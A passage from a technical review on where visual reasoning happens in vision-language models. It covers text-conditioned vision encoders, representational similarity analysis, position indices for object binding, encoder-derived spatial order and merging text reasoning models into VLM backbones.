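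At 130 million parameters, the step-by-step version solved 78.6% of new word problems, and the direct version solved 1.2%. In another task, which mixes text and drawing, the model traces one of several crossing curves and adds up the numbers along it. The step-by-step version scored 49.2% on this task and the direct version scored 17.0%. Training the direct version four times as long raised its score only to 17.2%. Both versions make each picture by repeated denoising, so denoising evidently does not replace the written steps.

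These models are small and work on narrow sets of artificial problems, but they have no language model that could be doing the reasoning. They also make it unusually easy to test whether a system uses its own intermediate results, which is the most demanding test of reasoning, because the picture is the model's only memory between steps. An experimenter could change an intermediate sum in the picture from 17 to 18 and check whether the final answer also rises by one, or whether the model recomputes the sum from the printed question.

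## What changes when the question enters the vision encoder

An ordinary vision encoder cannot pick out the circle in the coloured-shapes example because it does not receive the question. Several research groups have removed that limit by feeding text into the encoder. If such an encoder can reason through a question, the visual stream can do more than extract features, although some of the reasoning may have happened in the network that processed the text.

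### How SteerViT adds text to a frozen encoder

Ruthardt and colleagues' SteerViT joins two pretrained networks without changing their weights. One is an image encoder, usually a 12-layer DINOv2. The other is RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which turns each token of a prompt such as "the fruit bowl with fresh red apples" into a vector. A small trainable network maps these text vectors into the space of the image encoder's patch vectors, producing the vectors called H below.

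In every other layer of the ViT, the patches attend to the text. This cross-attention works like ordinary attention, except that the queries come from the patches while the keys and values come from the text. If Z stands for the patch vectors and CA(Z, H) for the result of the cross-attention, the update is

Z_new = Z + tanh(α) · CA(Z, H)

Each of these layers has its own α, a single learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the untrained system behaves exactly like DINOv2, and the text's influence grows gradually during training. Suppose a patch has the vector (3, 1), the cross-attention returns (1, 2), and α has reached 0.5, which makes tanh(α) about 0.46. The patch's new vector is (3, 1) + 0.46 × (1, 2) = (3.46, 1.92).

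Because the values come from the text, each patch receives a weighted average of text vectors, and the picture affects only the weights. Even a patch of blank wall receives some mixture of text vectors. A probe that finds "fruit bowl" in a patch may therefore be detecting information from the prompt, not the image.

Ruthardt and colleagues trained only the added parts, about 21 million parameters, on 2.28 million pairs of images and phrases. The task was referring segmentation, in which the network gets an image and a phrase and has to mark the patches that show what the phrase describes. For "the red square", the 16 patches inside the square should share all the probability.

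To test the result, the team built a retrieval benchmark called CORE. They took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene, such as kitchens and parks, and used an image editor to make five versions of each photograph, each with a different object added. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, the encoder has to find a different kitchen that also has a fruit bowl, by comparing summary vectors. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

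DINOv2 succeeded 43.7% of the time, since its summary vector mostly encodes the kitchen. SteerViT reached 96.0% when the prompt named the object. Naming a wrong object lowered accuracy by 48.3 points, to about the level of plain DINOv2, so the gain comes from the words in the prompt rather than the extra layers or training.

### Selecting an object after encoding

CORE tests the third operation in the coloured-shapes example, finding the object that the text names. The encoder processes both pictures with the same prompt, so to score well it only has to record whether the named object is present, not relate one object to another. SAM 3, a model built to outline whatever a phrase describes, averages about 93% on the same benchmark.

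Selection doesn't have to happen inside the encoder either. Ruthardt and colleagues trained a version that adds the text only after the last layer:

| Encoder | No text | Text after the last layer | Text inside the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 21.8% | 41.0% | 74.9% |
| SigLIP | 38.3% | 75.4% | 91.3% |
| DINOv2 | 43.7% | 93.3% | 96.0% |

With DINOv2, adding the text at the end works almost as well as adding it earlier, so the frozen patch vectors must already represent the fruit bowl in a usable form, even though the summary vector mostly ignores it. Adding the text earlier helps MAE most, the encoder whose patches carried hardly any same-object signal. Perhaps the text compensates for weak grouping, but three encoders are too few to tell.

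The SigLIP gap may partly arise because little processing happens after the text is introduced in the late version. In *Query-Adaptive Recurrent Tokenization*, Balaji, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) kept the newer SigLIP 2 frozen and put a larger trained module after it. The module scores each patch for relevance to the text, then summarises the relevant patches over several rounds. This raised accuracy on CORE from 68.5% to 92.0%, about what SteerViT achieved with text inside the older SigLIP. A VLM's language backbone has many more layers that could do the same processing.

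Text inside the encoder matters more for fine detail. On PODS, a benchmark for recognising a particular mug or shoe among others of its kind, with a detailed description SteerViT scored 58.1% and the late version scored 36.6%. When the prompt was just "mug" or "shoe", the two were nearly equal, at 27.9% and 26.5%. Detailed descriptions come closer to testing composition because they have several attributes to combine. But a network could also score each attribute separately and add up the scores, which would not require binding.

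Phrases that combine an attribute with an object are a better test. In one example, "black sheep" and "white sheep" directed SteerViT's attention to different animals. SteerViT also took longer to learn complex phrases than simple selection. Its accuracy on CORE had reached 95.3% after 50,000 training steps, while its accuracy at outlining objects from longer descriptions kept rising, from 63.4% to 70.6%, over the next 400,000.

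### Answering questions with an encoder

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) describes LIVE, a method that goes beyond selection. A frozen text encoder turns the question into a vector, which enters the ViT alongside the patches. Training adjusts the ViT so that its output vector matches the text vector of the correct answer. To answer a question, the system picks the closest match from a list of candidate answers, without a language backbone.

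A version with a ViT of about 87 million parameters scored 71.2% on GQA, a benchmark with many questions about relations between objects in photographs. SigLIP, the encoder it started from, scored 12.0% without the question as input. LLaVA, an early VLM with about 13 billion parameters, scored 63.3%, but it had to write its answers, while the ViT version chose from a list, which is easier.

This is good evidence that a small network can answer relational questions inside the visual stream, but the controls don't show how it does so. A version given "Caption the image." instead of each question scored 13.1% on GQA, down from 67.4% for the matching model. No system could do well without knowing the question, so the drop is little evidence of reasoning. A more useful control would give the network the right question with a grey picture, to measure how many answers it can guess from the wording.

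The same neutral prompt made much less difference on MMVP, a benchmark of look-alike pictures, where the score fell from 69.5% to 65.1%. Most of LIVE's advantage on MMVP seems to come from better training data.

Mao and colleagues also varied the layer at which the question enters. Accuracy on GQA was 67.4% at layer 1, 67.8% at layer 4 and 68.2% at layer 8. They suggest that relational questions benefit from more abstract features, but differences this small are weak evidence for that. The results show more clearly that over half of the network can run without the question and lose no accuracy. SteerViT is consistent with this when the encoder is DINOv2. Its vectors stay close to those of plain DINOv2 until the last few layers, then change sharply. With MAE the change is gradual, and with SigLIP it is largest in the middle layers.

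### Representational similarity analysis

*Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* (ICML 2026) directly tests whether symbolic mechanisms can emerge inside the visual stream. According to its abstract, the researchers trained a language-conditioned ViT and used predicates to label what its layers represent. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a given case. For a question about a circle, examples would be "the picture contains a circle" and "the answer is yes".

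The study compares the layers with the predicates using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the table RSA is based on, which has one row and one column per stimulus and whose entries give the dissimilarity between the responses to each pair. The researcher makes one such table from a network's vectors and another from a hypothesis, then computes the correlation between them. *Representational geometry* explains that this avoids having to match neurons in one system to neurons in another.

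Take four pictures with one shape each, and the question "Is there a circle that is red?"

- A: red circle (yes)
- B: blue circle (no)
- C: red square (no)
- D: blue square (no)

Suppose that each layer represents a picture by a single number. In a middle layer, the numbers for A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 5 and 6. In the final layer they are 0, 5, 6 and 7. The distances between pictures are then as follows, with a 1 in the last two columns if the pair differs on the predicate and a 0 if it does not:

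| Pair | Middle-layer distance | Final-layer distance | "Contains a circle" | "The answer is yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, D | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this invented network, the middle-layer distances have a correlation of 0.96 with the circle predicate and 0.17 with the answer predicate. In the final layer, the correlations are 0.19 and 0.96. The network groups pictures first by whether they contain a circle and later by answer.

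### The three reported stages

The ICML study reports a similar progression. In a middle layer, scenes that contain the entity named in the question separate from scenes that don't, which the study calls feature binding. In a later layer, the scenes with the entity divide further by object, which the study calls object grounding. In the final layer, the scenes regroup by answer. Activation patching also supports this sequence.

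If the sequence holds up, it goes beyond what SteerViT shows. The question doesn't contain the answer, so the network has to find the relevant object and then get the answer from the picture. A text encoder can't have worked out the answer in advance, because it has no access to the picture.

Of the three stages, however, the earlier ones are more informative about how the network reaches its answers. Any network that learns to answer correctly has to separate the answers by its output, and LIVE's training goal directly requires this of its final layer. The goal doesn't determine what happens in the earlier stages.

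The reported grouping also doesn't justify the name "feature binding", because separating scenes with a circle from scenes without one requires only detection. Showing binding would require an entity such as a red square, and scenes without it that still contain a red circle and a blue square.

The invented network above also illustrates another weakness of RSA. Its middle layer has a correlation of only 0.17 with the answer, yet a simple rule recovers the answer from that layer perfectly (yes if the number is below 0.5, otherwise no). RSA mainly detects the distinctions that account for most of the distance between vectors, and barely detects smaller ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this problem by comparing pairs of small networks, and warns that RSA can mislead when some features drive a representation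 more than others. The three stages may therefore show the order in which distinctions become prominent, which need not be the order in which the network computes them.

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar computation either. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. In these networks, RSA reliably reflects whether two networks compute the same function only if constraints force them into a unique representation.

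The choice of predicates also matters, because RSA can only compare hypotheses that someone has written down. In the four pictures, "contains a circle" and "contains something round" give identical tables, so no correlation could distinguish them. The text alone can also create clusters. If the cases use different questions, those that share a question have similar text vectors added to their patches, so they might group together even if the pictures were blank. Comparing different pictures under one question would rule this out.

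Patching answers some of these objections, but a patch that changes the answer still doesn't show that a stage does what its name implies.

### Composition that arrives with the text

Before a network can find the circle and then its left-hand neighbour, some part of the system has to derive those steps and their order from the question. A text encoder could do this before the ViT receives any input. In SteerViT's standard version, the text encoder has about four times as many parameters as the image encoder, so it is misleading to describe such a system as vision without a language model.

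Mao and colleagues acknowledge that LIVE depends on its text encoder. They write that pretrained text encoders often handle deeply compositional prompts poorly, and that LIVE works best with simple, direct questions. A weak text encoder would matter less if the ViT could parse the structure of a question by itself.

The closest existing test comes from Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*. Their encoder, TIE, lets patches attend to the question and passes its output to an ordinary language backbone. They trained versions that differ in the text the encoder receives, and compared them with a standard encoder that had the same extra training:

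| Text given to the encoder | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (standard encoder) | 60.49 |
| Question, processed by a text encoder | 62.02 |
| Question, as separate word vectors | 61.42 |
| Filler ("A A A A ...") of the same length | 60.29 |

The filler shows that extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Separate word vectors, which contain no analysis of the sentence, provide about 60% of the gain. The words also can't attend to one another inside TIE's encoder, so the text positions can't supply that analysis.

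The gain may not come from composition in the visual stream, because most of the benchmarks involve reading documents, charts or text in photographs. Finding the words "provident fund" on a scanned page helps to answer a question about the provident fund, whatever the question's grammar. The language backbone also receives the full question and can do any remaining reasoning. Giving the encoder a generic request to summarise the image at test time kept about two thirds of the gain, so the specific question added only half a point.

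A better control would train the same text-conditioned encoder twice, once with vectors from a text encoder and once with separate word vectors that include each word's position. Neither version would have a language backbone. Both would be tested on pairs of questions made of the same words, such as "Is the square left of the circle?" and "Is the circle left of the square?", including some with combinations of shapes and colours missing from training. If the version with separate word vectors succeeded, the visual stream would have to be working out the structure of the question as well as applying it to the picture. If only the version with a text encoder succeeded, the structure probably came from the text encoder's vectors, although the visual stream would still have to apply it.

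One could test the second part, whether the visual stream carries out the steps, by swapping the state for "circle" with the one for "triangle", as in the earlier example with three shapes. In a design like SteerViT, the original question enters again two layers later and could undo the swap. Setting α to zero in all later layers would prevent this by switching off their text input, but the test works only if the network still answers correctly with that input off and no swap made.

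### Encoders that never receive the question

Most deployed encoders can't have the three stages, because they produce an image's vectors without using the question. Thirukovalluru and colleagues describe this as the standard design and name InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL as examples. Balaji and colleagues still described leading encoders this way in October 2026.

The finding about frozen features does carry over. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 represent small, inconspicuous objects well enough for a later component to select them by name, without any change to the encoder. In an ordinary VLM, that component is the language backbone. There, a prompt can also alter the visual tokens if it comes before them, and *Visual symbolic mechanisms* reports symbols based on an object's position. The text-conditioned encoders show that a ViT can do some of this work when its training and architecture allow it, but not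 that the ViT inside an ordinary VLM does.

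## Where a vision-language model gets the spatial order of objects

To find the circle and then the shape to its left, the language backbone needs a way to distinguish objects and a record of their positions. Current models have both, and the record of positions comes mostly from the vision encoder, although the backbone can build a weaker one itself.

### Position indices

In the ICLR 2026 version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues studied how seven VLMs distinguish objects. They gave each model a picture of coloured shapes and a caption that left one out, such as "There is an orange triangle and a", and the model had to name the missing shape.

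The models solve this with what the researchers call position IDs. A position ID is a vector that stands for an object's place in the picture, whatever its colour or shape. It works like a seat number, which doesn't identify the person in the seat but makes it possible to find out. In Qwen2-VL, the process has three steps:

1. At the words "orange triangle", attention heads in layers 12 to 16 find the matching patches and retrieve the triangle's index.
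2. At the last word of the caption, heads in layers 18 and 19 select the index of the object that the caption has not mentioned.
3. Heads in layers 20 to 27 use the selected index to find that object's patches and retrieve its colour and shape.

To find the heads for the first step, the team ran the same caption on a picture with the two objects swapped, then copied the outputs of individual heads from that run into the original one. This gives the words "orange triangle" the other object's index, so the model should treat the other object as already mentioned and complete the caption with "orange triangle" again.

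The team chose the heads by this effect, so a separate test on photorealistic pictures of two coloured animals is better evidence. They estimated the indices for "left" and "right" by averaging head outputs over many pictures, then exchanged one for the other inside the model:

o_new = o + α(d_right − d_left)

Here o is a head's output, the two d's are the averages and α sets the strength of the edit. If the model was about to name the colour of the left-hand animal, the edit should make it name the colour of the right-hand one. The edits worked more than 79% of the time in all seven models and at all three steps, though that figure is somewhat high because it uses the strength and number of heads that worked best. The averages mix animals of several colours, so the model must have used the index to look up the colour in the picture.

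The indices also help with questions about relations, such as the colour of the object directly left of another. Adding the correct object's index, estimated from the caption task, raised accuracy in the five models that still had room to improve. This shows that the two tasks share the final lookup, but not how a model finds the left-hand neighbour, because the added index already identifies it.

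Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, found that indices also tie objects in a picture to statements in the text. In their task, the picture shows a green sphere and a red cube, the text places item P in the green object, and the model is asked what the sphere contains. When they replaced the sphere's visual tokens with those of a cone from another picture, the model placed item P in the cone, even though the cone's colour did not match the text.

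### Interference between indices

VLMs make more binding errors when objects share features. For example, they confuse a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle more often than four different shapes in four different colours. Assouel and colleagues found that the indices are less distinct in such pictures, probably because the words "red square" also partly match the red circle and the blue square.

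To test whether poor indices cause the errors, researchers took clean indices from pictures with distinct objects and wrote them into the selection heads while the model processed pictures whose objects shared features.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, clean indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |
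| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

The clean indices recovered half of the lost accuracy in the smallest Qwen model, about 30% in the next two models and 11% in the last. Poor indices therefore cause some binding errors. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got 38% of the pictures wrong with clean indices, so the experiment doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that binding errors trace "directly to failures in these mechanisms". Either the edit was imperfect or many errors arise elsewhere, for example when the model retrieves the features.

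The study does not establish where the indices come from. The models' position embeddings cannot fully explain them, because something must give all the patches of one object the same index.

### Telling order from colour

Kelly Cui, Prakash and colleagues took up the question of origin in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, using five VLMs from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. They first checked that the models use order at all, with pictures of three squares in a row. For example:

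| Run | Squares, left to right | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | red, green, blue | Which colour is left of the green square? | red |
| Source | brown, grey, black | Which colour is right of the grey square? | black |

The experimenter copies the vector at the last token from the source run into the original run, one layer at a time. If the vector contains the colour that the source run retrieved, the answer becomes "black". If it contains only "the third square", the model looks up the third square of the original picture and answers "blue".

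In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching any layer up to 19 left the answer as "red". Patching any layer from 20 to 22 changed it to "blue", and patching any layer from 23 on changed it to "black". The other models showed the same sequence at different depths. So the model first identifies which square the question is about, then retrieves its colour.

The model therefore passes the most demanding test for reasoning, because it forms an intermediate result, "the third square", and then operates on it, though only by reading off a colour. The experiment doesn't show where the model gets from "right of the grey square" to "the third square", because that comparison has already happened in the source run.

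### Strips of background that carry order

Qwen2-VL-7B's backbone receives these pictures as a 12-by-12 grid of visual tokens, with four tokens for each square. The team trained a linear probe on the squares' tokens, just after the projector, to classify each token as belonging to the left, middle or right square. The probe was almost perfect on new pictures. They then applied it to the blank background. It gave the tokens above and below each square the same label as that square, so its predictions formed three vertical strips. When the squares were in a column, the strips were horizontal.

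To test whether the model uses the strips, the team made a mirror image of the picture, with the blue square on the left and the red one on the right. They replaced the strip around the original's red square with the strip around the mirror image's red square, and did the same for the blue squares. The colours stayed where they were, but each side now had vectors that the encoder had computed for the opposite side. When the question was which colour was left of the green square, the model's answer became "blue". Swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer.

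The comparison is uneven. Each strip is four tokens wide, so if the strips run the full height of the picture, exchanging them replaces 96 of the 144 visual tokens, while exchanging the squares replaces eight. In Gemma, the strips cover a smaller share of the picture (96 of 256 tokens) and exchanging them still works for squares in a row, so the number of tokens replaced probably doesn't explain the result. Exchanging the background without the squares would show whether the strips are enough by themselves.

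An earlier version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms* reports an experiment that seems to contradict this result. Editing only the object's own patches made Qwen2-VL-7B report the wrong object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The edit changed the patches' keys, the vectors that determine which patches a query finds, and it worked well only from layer 21 on, where the model looks up colours. It probably redirects the lookup after the model has selected a position, whereas the strip exchange changes which object the model treats as the one on the left. This difference explains part of the disagreement, but not why exchanging whole object tokens also fails in those late layers.

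Two of the five models differ from the rest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging the projector's output has no effect, and the answer flips only when the exchange is made in the backbone, from its first layers on. The order still comes from the encoder, because this model feeds extra encoder features directly into those layers. In Pixtral-12B, the exchange works only in layers 8 to 17 of the backbone, which seems to construct the order itself rather than get it from the encoder. Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about coloured squares correctly, while the other models scored 98% or more.

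### Coordinates and order

Position embeddings partly explain the strips. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at the input, so patches in the same column share something from the start. A probe detects the strips at the encoder's earliest layer, before any attention. Qwen2-VL's encoder instead uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors so that attention depends on how far apart two patches are. Its strips form over the first five to ten layers.

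Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested whether the encoder passes on more than coordinates. They used two layouts of three squares, one further left than the other, so that the last square of the left-hand layout occupies the same place as the first square of the right-hand layout. A probe with only coordinates could classify the other four squares correctly, but would get just one of the two squares in the shared place right, for an accuracy of five out of six, or 83%.

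The probe scored 81% at the earliest layer of Gemma's encoder, about what coordinates alone would give, and 99.6% by layer 15. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the probe's score rose from 23% to 99.9% by layer 10. The encoders therefore compute whether a square comes first or last, which requires information from other parts of the picture.

The coordinates remain as well. A probe trained on one layout and tested on the other scored at most 10% for Gemma and 60% for Qwen2-VL. After patching, the model's answers sometimes followed coordinates and sometimes followed order.

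### The backbone's own version

The team then removed the information about order from the backbone's input to see what it does without it. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after this change for coloured squares, other coloured shapes and everyday objects.

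| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Pixtral's accuracy on shapes went up, which is consistent with its backbone never having relied on the encoder for the order of objects. In the other models, the encoder clearly contributes a lot.

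The question always names the middle object, so a model that rules it out and guesses between the other two would score 50%. The paper instead puts chance at 33% and concludes that most models do better than guessing. Against the 50% baseline, scores of 57% to 64% are a modest success, and most of the results for everyday objects are failures.

Patching gives better evidence that the backbone rebuilds the order. When the encoder's order information is removed, swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B flips the answer. The order in those tokens must come from the backbone, which can still use each token's place in the input sequence. Unlike the encoder's version, the backbone's version is almost purely relative and contains little information about coordinates.

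Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that VLMs can switch to a different internal route when an experimenter blocks the usual one. They warn that such experiments show what a model could do rather than what it normally does.

### Mirroring only the position code

A different team tested the encoder's role without replacing any visual tokens. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, left every pixel in place and changed only the position that the encoder assigns to each patch. With W columns, a patch in column w gets the position code of column

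w′ = W − 1 − w

In a picture with 16 columns, numbered from 0, mirroring the position code gives a patch in column 2 the code for column 13. If the model uses this code to tell left from right, it should answer as it would for the mirrored photograph. The researchers also mirrored the positions that the backbone assigns to the visual tokens.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
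|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the answer for the mirrored photo, no edit | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Agreement after mirroring the encoder's positions | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
| Answers changed by mirroring the backbone's positions | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The last row covers only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the mirrored photograph. It is weak evidence about Qwen2.5-VL-7B because that model's backbone barely distinguishes neighbouring columns by position. InternVL3's backbone does distinguish them, but mirroring its positions still changed very little. Reversing the order in which the visual tokens arrive changed at most about 3% of the left-right answers in these three models.

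The 93% should also be read with caution, because with only two possible answers, anything that disrupts the position code can flip the answer. Shifting the code by half the picture's width flipped 78% to 84% of answers. The researchers therefore compared random rearrangements of the columns. Those that reversed the order of the two objects flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than those that preserved it. So the models follow the objects' order in the code, but part of the effect comes from disruption.

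Completely removing the encoder's horizontal code from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B reduced accuracy on left-right questions to 48–50%, which is chance level, but changed accuracy on up-down questions by at most 5.6 points. So the backbone's backup hardly helps on photographs, which is consistent with the modest results with the coloured squares.

A backbone can use token order when the task depends on it. When Cui, Yang and colleagues split pictures into two halves and had InternVL3-2B encode each half separately, swapping the halves reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 63.0%. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that shuffling all the visual tokens before they reach the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B reduces accuracy only slightly on standard benchmarks. But many of those benchmarks' questions can be answered without knowing the layout, and according to Cui, Yang and colleagues, shuffling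 reduces accuracy far more on an artificial benchmark without such questions.

### Strengthening the order signal in photographs

Cui, Prakash and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes on ordinary photographs from COCO. The models had to say, for example, whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper. Each question came twice, with the two options in either order, and the model had to get both right, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers took the directions that their probes use to read order and added them to every visual token:

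v_new = v + α·p

Intervening along a probe direction p with strength α corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions.

Those figures use the best strength for each photograph, which can't be known in advance. With one fixed strength, the edit corrected 27% and 43%. When the researchers chose the strength using some failures and tested it on others, the edit corrected 22% to 38%, compared with 0% to 19% for random directions.

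The edit also makes some correct answers wrong. With the edit at a fixed strength of 6, accuracy over all 440 questions rose from 60% to 71% for Qwen2-VL-2B, but only from 52.7% to 53.6% for Gemma. Asking Qwen2-VL-2B to reason step by step instead raised its accuracy to 75%, but the same instruction lowered Gemma's to 46%. Larger models have little room to improve, since Qwen2-VL-7B already got 96% of its questions right and Qwen3-VL-8B got 98.6%.

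How the edit works is also unclear. Every token receives the same addition, so the addition can't contain the location of the dog or the newspaper and must change how the backbone processes information already there. The gap between probe directions and random ones is good evidence that the probe directions matter in natural photographs, but it doesn't show that a weak order signal caused the original failures.

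### A layout, or reasoning about it

The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the backbone has to choose between red and blue. The encoder could still compare the objects in advance, and it partly does so by representing which object is "first" and which is "last". In a row of three squares, that representation provides most of the information the backbone needs, since the square "left of the middle one" is always the first.

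The backbone still seems to do a good deal of processing to use the layout. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that backbones copy an object's location onto the word for that object in the question. In the coloured-shapes example, the word "circle" would receive the circle's location. The researchers changed these locations in 11 VLMs while the models answered left-right questions about photographs. In the median model, this reversed which answer was more likely in about 64% of cases, while random vectors of the same size did so in 29.5%. The high rate for random vectors reflects how strong the edits were, but the gap is large.

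Salazar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by giving Qwen3-VL-4B conflicting information. They kept the visual tokens from one picture but replaced the states of the question's words in every layer with those from a run on another picture. When the question was about spatial relations, the answer matched the picture that the word states came from 98% of the time with artificial pictures and 91% with photographs. When the question was about what an object was, the answer almost always matched the picture that the visual tokens came from. Spatial information therefore passes through the states of the question's words before it reaches the answer, and a comparison that depends on the question would have to take place in those states.

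Training a model to answer spatial questions better also seems to change mainly the backbone. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested this with SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned for this purpose, by separately swapping its encoder and backbone with those of the original model. The original encoder with the fine-tuned backbone kept all of the improvement, while the fine-tuned encoder with the original backbone scored 4.1 points below the original model. In most of the remaining errors across their models, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question asked about. For instance, it might put the cup to the left of the plate and the plate to the left of the cup. These answers contradict each other, so a better record of positions might not fix such errors.

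For some questions about three-dimensional scenes, the flat layout of image patches is only a clue to the answer, and the model has to work out the real arrangement of the objects from it. *SpatialProbe* (2026) tested 18 VLMs on above/below questions about such scenes. The models were right 90% of the time when the upper object also appeared higher in the picture, and 35% of the time when it did not.

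## What the language layers add to visual evidence

A VLM's language backbone usually learns to reason from text before its developers connect it to a vision encoder. If that skill carries over to images, a backbone trained on better text should answer visual questions more accurately, even with the same encoder.

### Reasoning skill that comes from text

Han, Tong and colleagues (*Learning to See Before Seeing*, 2025) tested this by training more than a hundred language models from scratch. In one series, each model had 3 billion parameters and read 30 billion tokens, and the team varied the share of reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science. They then connected each model to a vision encoder and trained it on the same images and questions.

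Accuracy on visual questions rose steadily as the share of reasoning text increased to about 75% of the total. Text describing how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. On reasoning-heavy questions, accuracy rose nearly identically with three different encoders. One was a masked autoencoder, whose patches carry hardly any signal about which ones belong to the same object, so the benefit does not seem to depend on an encoder that groups patches well. On questions that mostly test perception, such as reading text in a picture, the trends differed by encoder.

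This is good evidence that part of a VLM's skill at visual reasoning comes from text, but it is less clear how large that part is. When the models had to explain their answers, another language model judged 4.5% of the explanations logically sound. Replacing all other training text with code raised that share to only 9.5%. Han and colleagues also found that models can answer some visual questions from the wording alone, so some of the gain may come from better guessing.

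Their largest experiment fits the theory poorly. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with 33% reasoning text and the other with 52%. The VLM built on the second model scored 2.7 points higher on general visual questions and 2.1 points higher on reading text and charts. It gained only 0.7 points on questions that need knowledge and multi-step reasoning, and 0.3 points on the category that includes counting and spatial questions. If the extra reasoning text had mainly taught reasoning, the last two gains should have been the larger ones, although the two mixtures also differed in other ways.

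### Merging a text model into a VLM

Model merging is a more direct way to transfer reasoning from text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, combined the language backbone of a VLM with a text-only model that its developers had trained on mathematics. Both came from the same base language model, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The merged backbone is

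θ_merged = θ_base + λ(θ_VLM − θ_base) + (1 − λ)(θ_maths − θ_base)

Here θ stands for a model's weights, and each difference is the change from training. The main experiments used λ = 0.9. If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the VLM and 0.5 in the maths model, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1.31. Merging requires no further training and leaves the vision encoder and projector unchanged.

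The table shows the results for LLaVA-NeXT, a VLM with about 8 billion parameters, before and after merging with a maths model called Dart.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-NeXT | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, maths questions | 25.4% | 28.9% |
| MathVista, general questions | 51.7% | 48.7% |
| MathVerse, most of the problem in text | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| MathVerse, whole problem in the picture | 16.0% | 17.4% |
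| DynaMath | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| MathVision | 13.8% | 14.8% |

The maths gains are real but modest, and they are largest where the text already states most of the problem. The merged model also wrote much longer answers, more than two and a half times the original length on geometry and algebra questions, and accuracy rose most on the kinds of question where length grew most. So merging may mainly have taught the VLM to write out its working. That is reasoning in the backbone, but it doesn't necessarily include any new way of comparing objects in a picture.

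### Perception and reasoning within the backbone

To find the layers responsible, Chen and colleagues first put the base language model's weights back into the original LLaVA-NeXT, one layer at a time. Accuracy on general visual questions fell most when they replaced early layers, so those layers hold much of what the backbone learned from images. Accuracy on maths questions rose, which suggests that learning to handle images had made the backbone worse at maths.

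Next they restored the original VLM's weights in the merged model, again one layer at a time. This time accuracy on maths questions fell most when they restored layers from about the fifth onwards. The researchers conclude that perception sits mainly in the early layers and reasoning in the middle-to-late ones, though the range from the fifth layer onwards covers most of the 32-layer backbone.

All of these layers are in the language backbone, so "perception" here means the backbone's handling of the visual tokens. Every version of the model had the same encoder, so the study cannot show whether the encoder groups patches, binds colours to shapes or compares objects. The early layers also matter for reasoning questions. The team disabled single layers of LLaVA-NeXT by making all the weights in a layer equal. Disabling early-to-middle layers lowered accuracy the most on both kinds of question,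 by up to 25 points on general questions and 10 on maths.

A later study, *FRISM* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on a neat division by layer. It found that plain merging often fails on newer VLMs. Merging in a text reasoning model at a weight of 0.1 lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six visual reasoning benchmarks from 47.4 to 46.4, and a weight of 0.15 lowered it to 26.9. However, the 32-billion-parameter version improved from 57.3 to 58.7.

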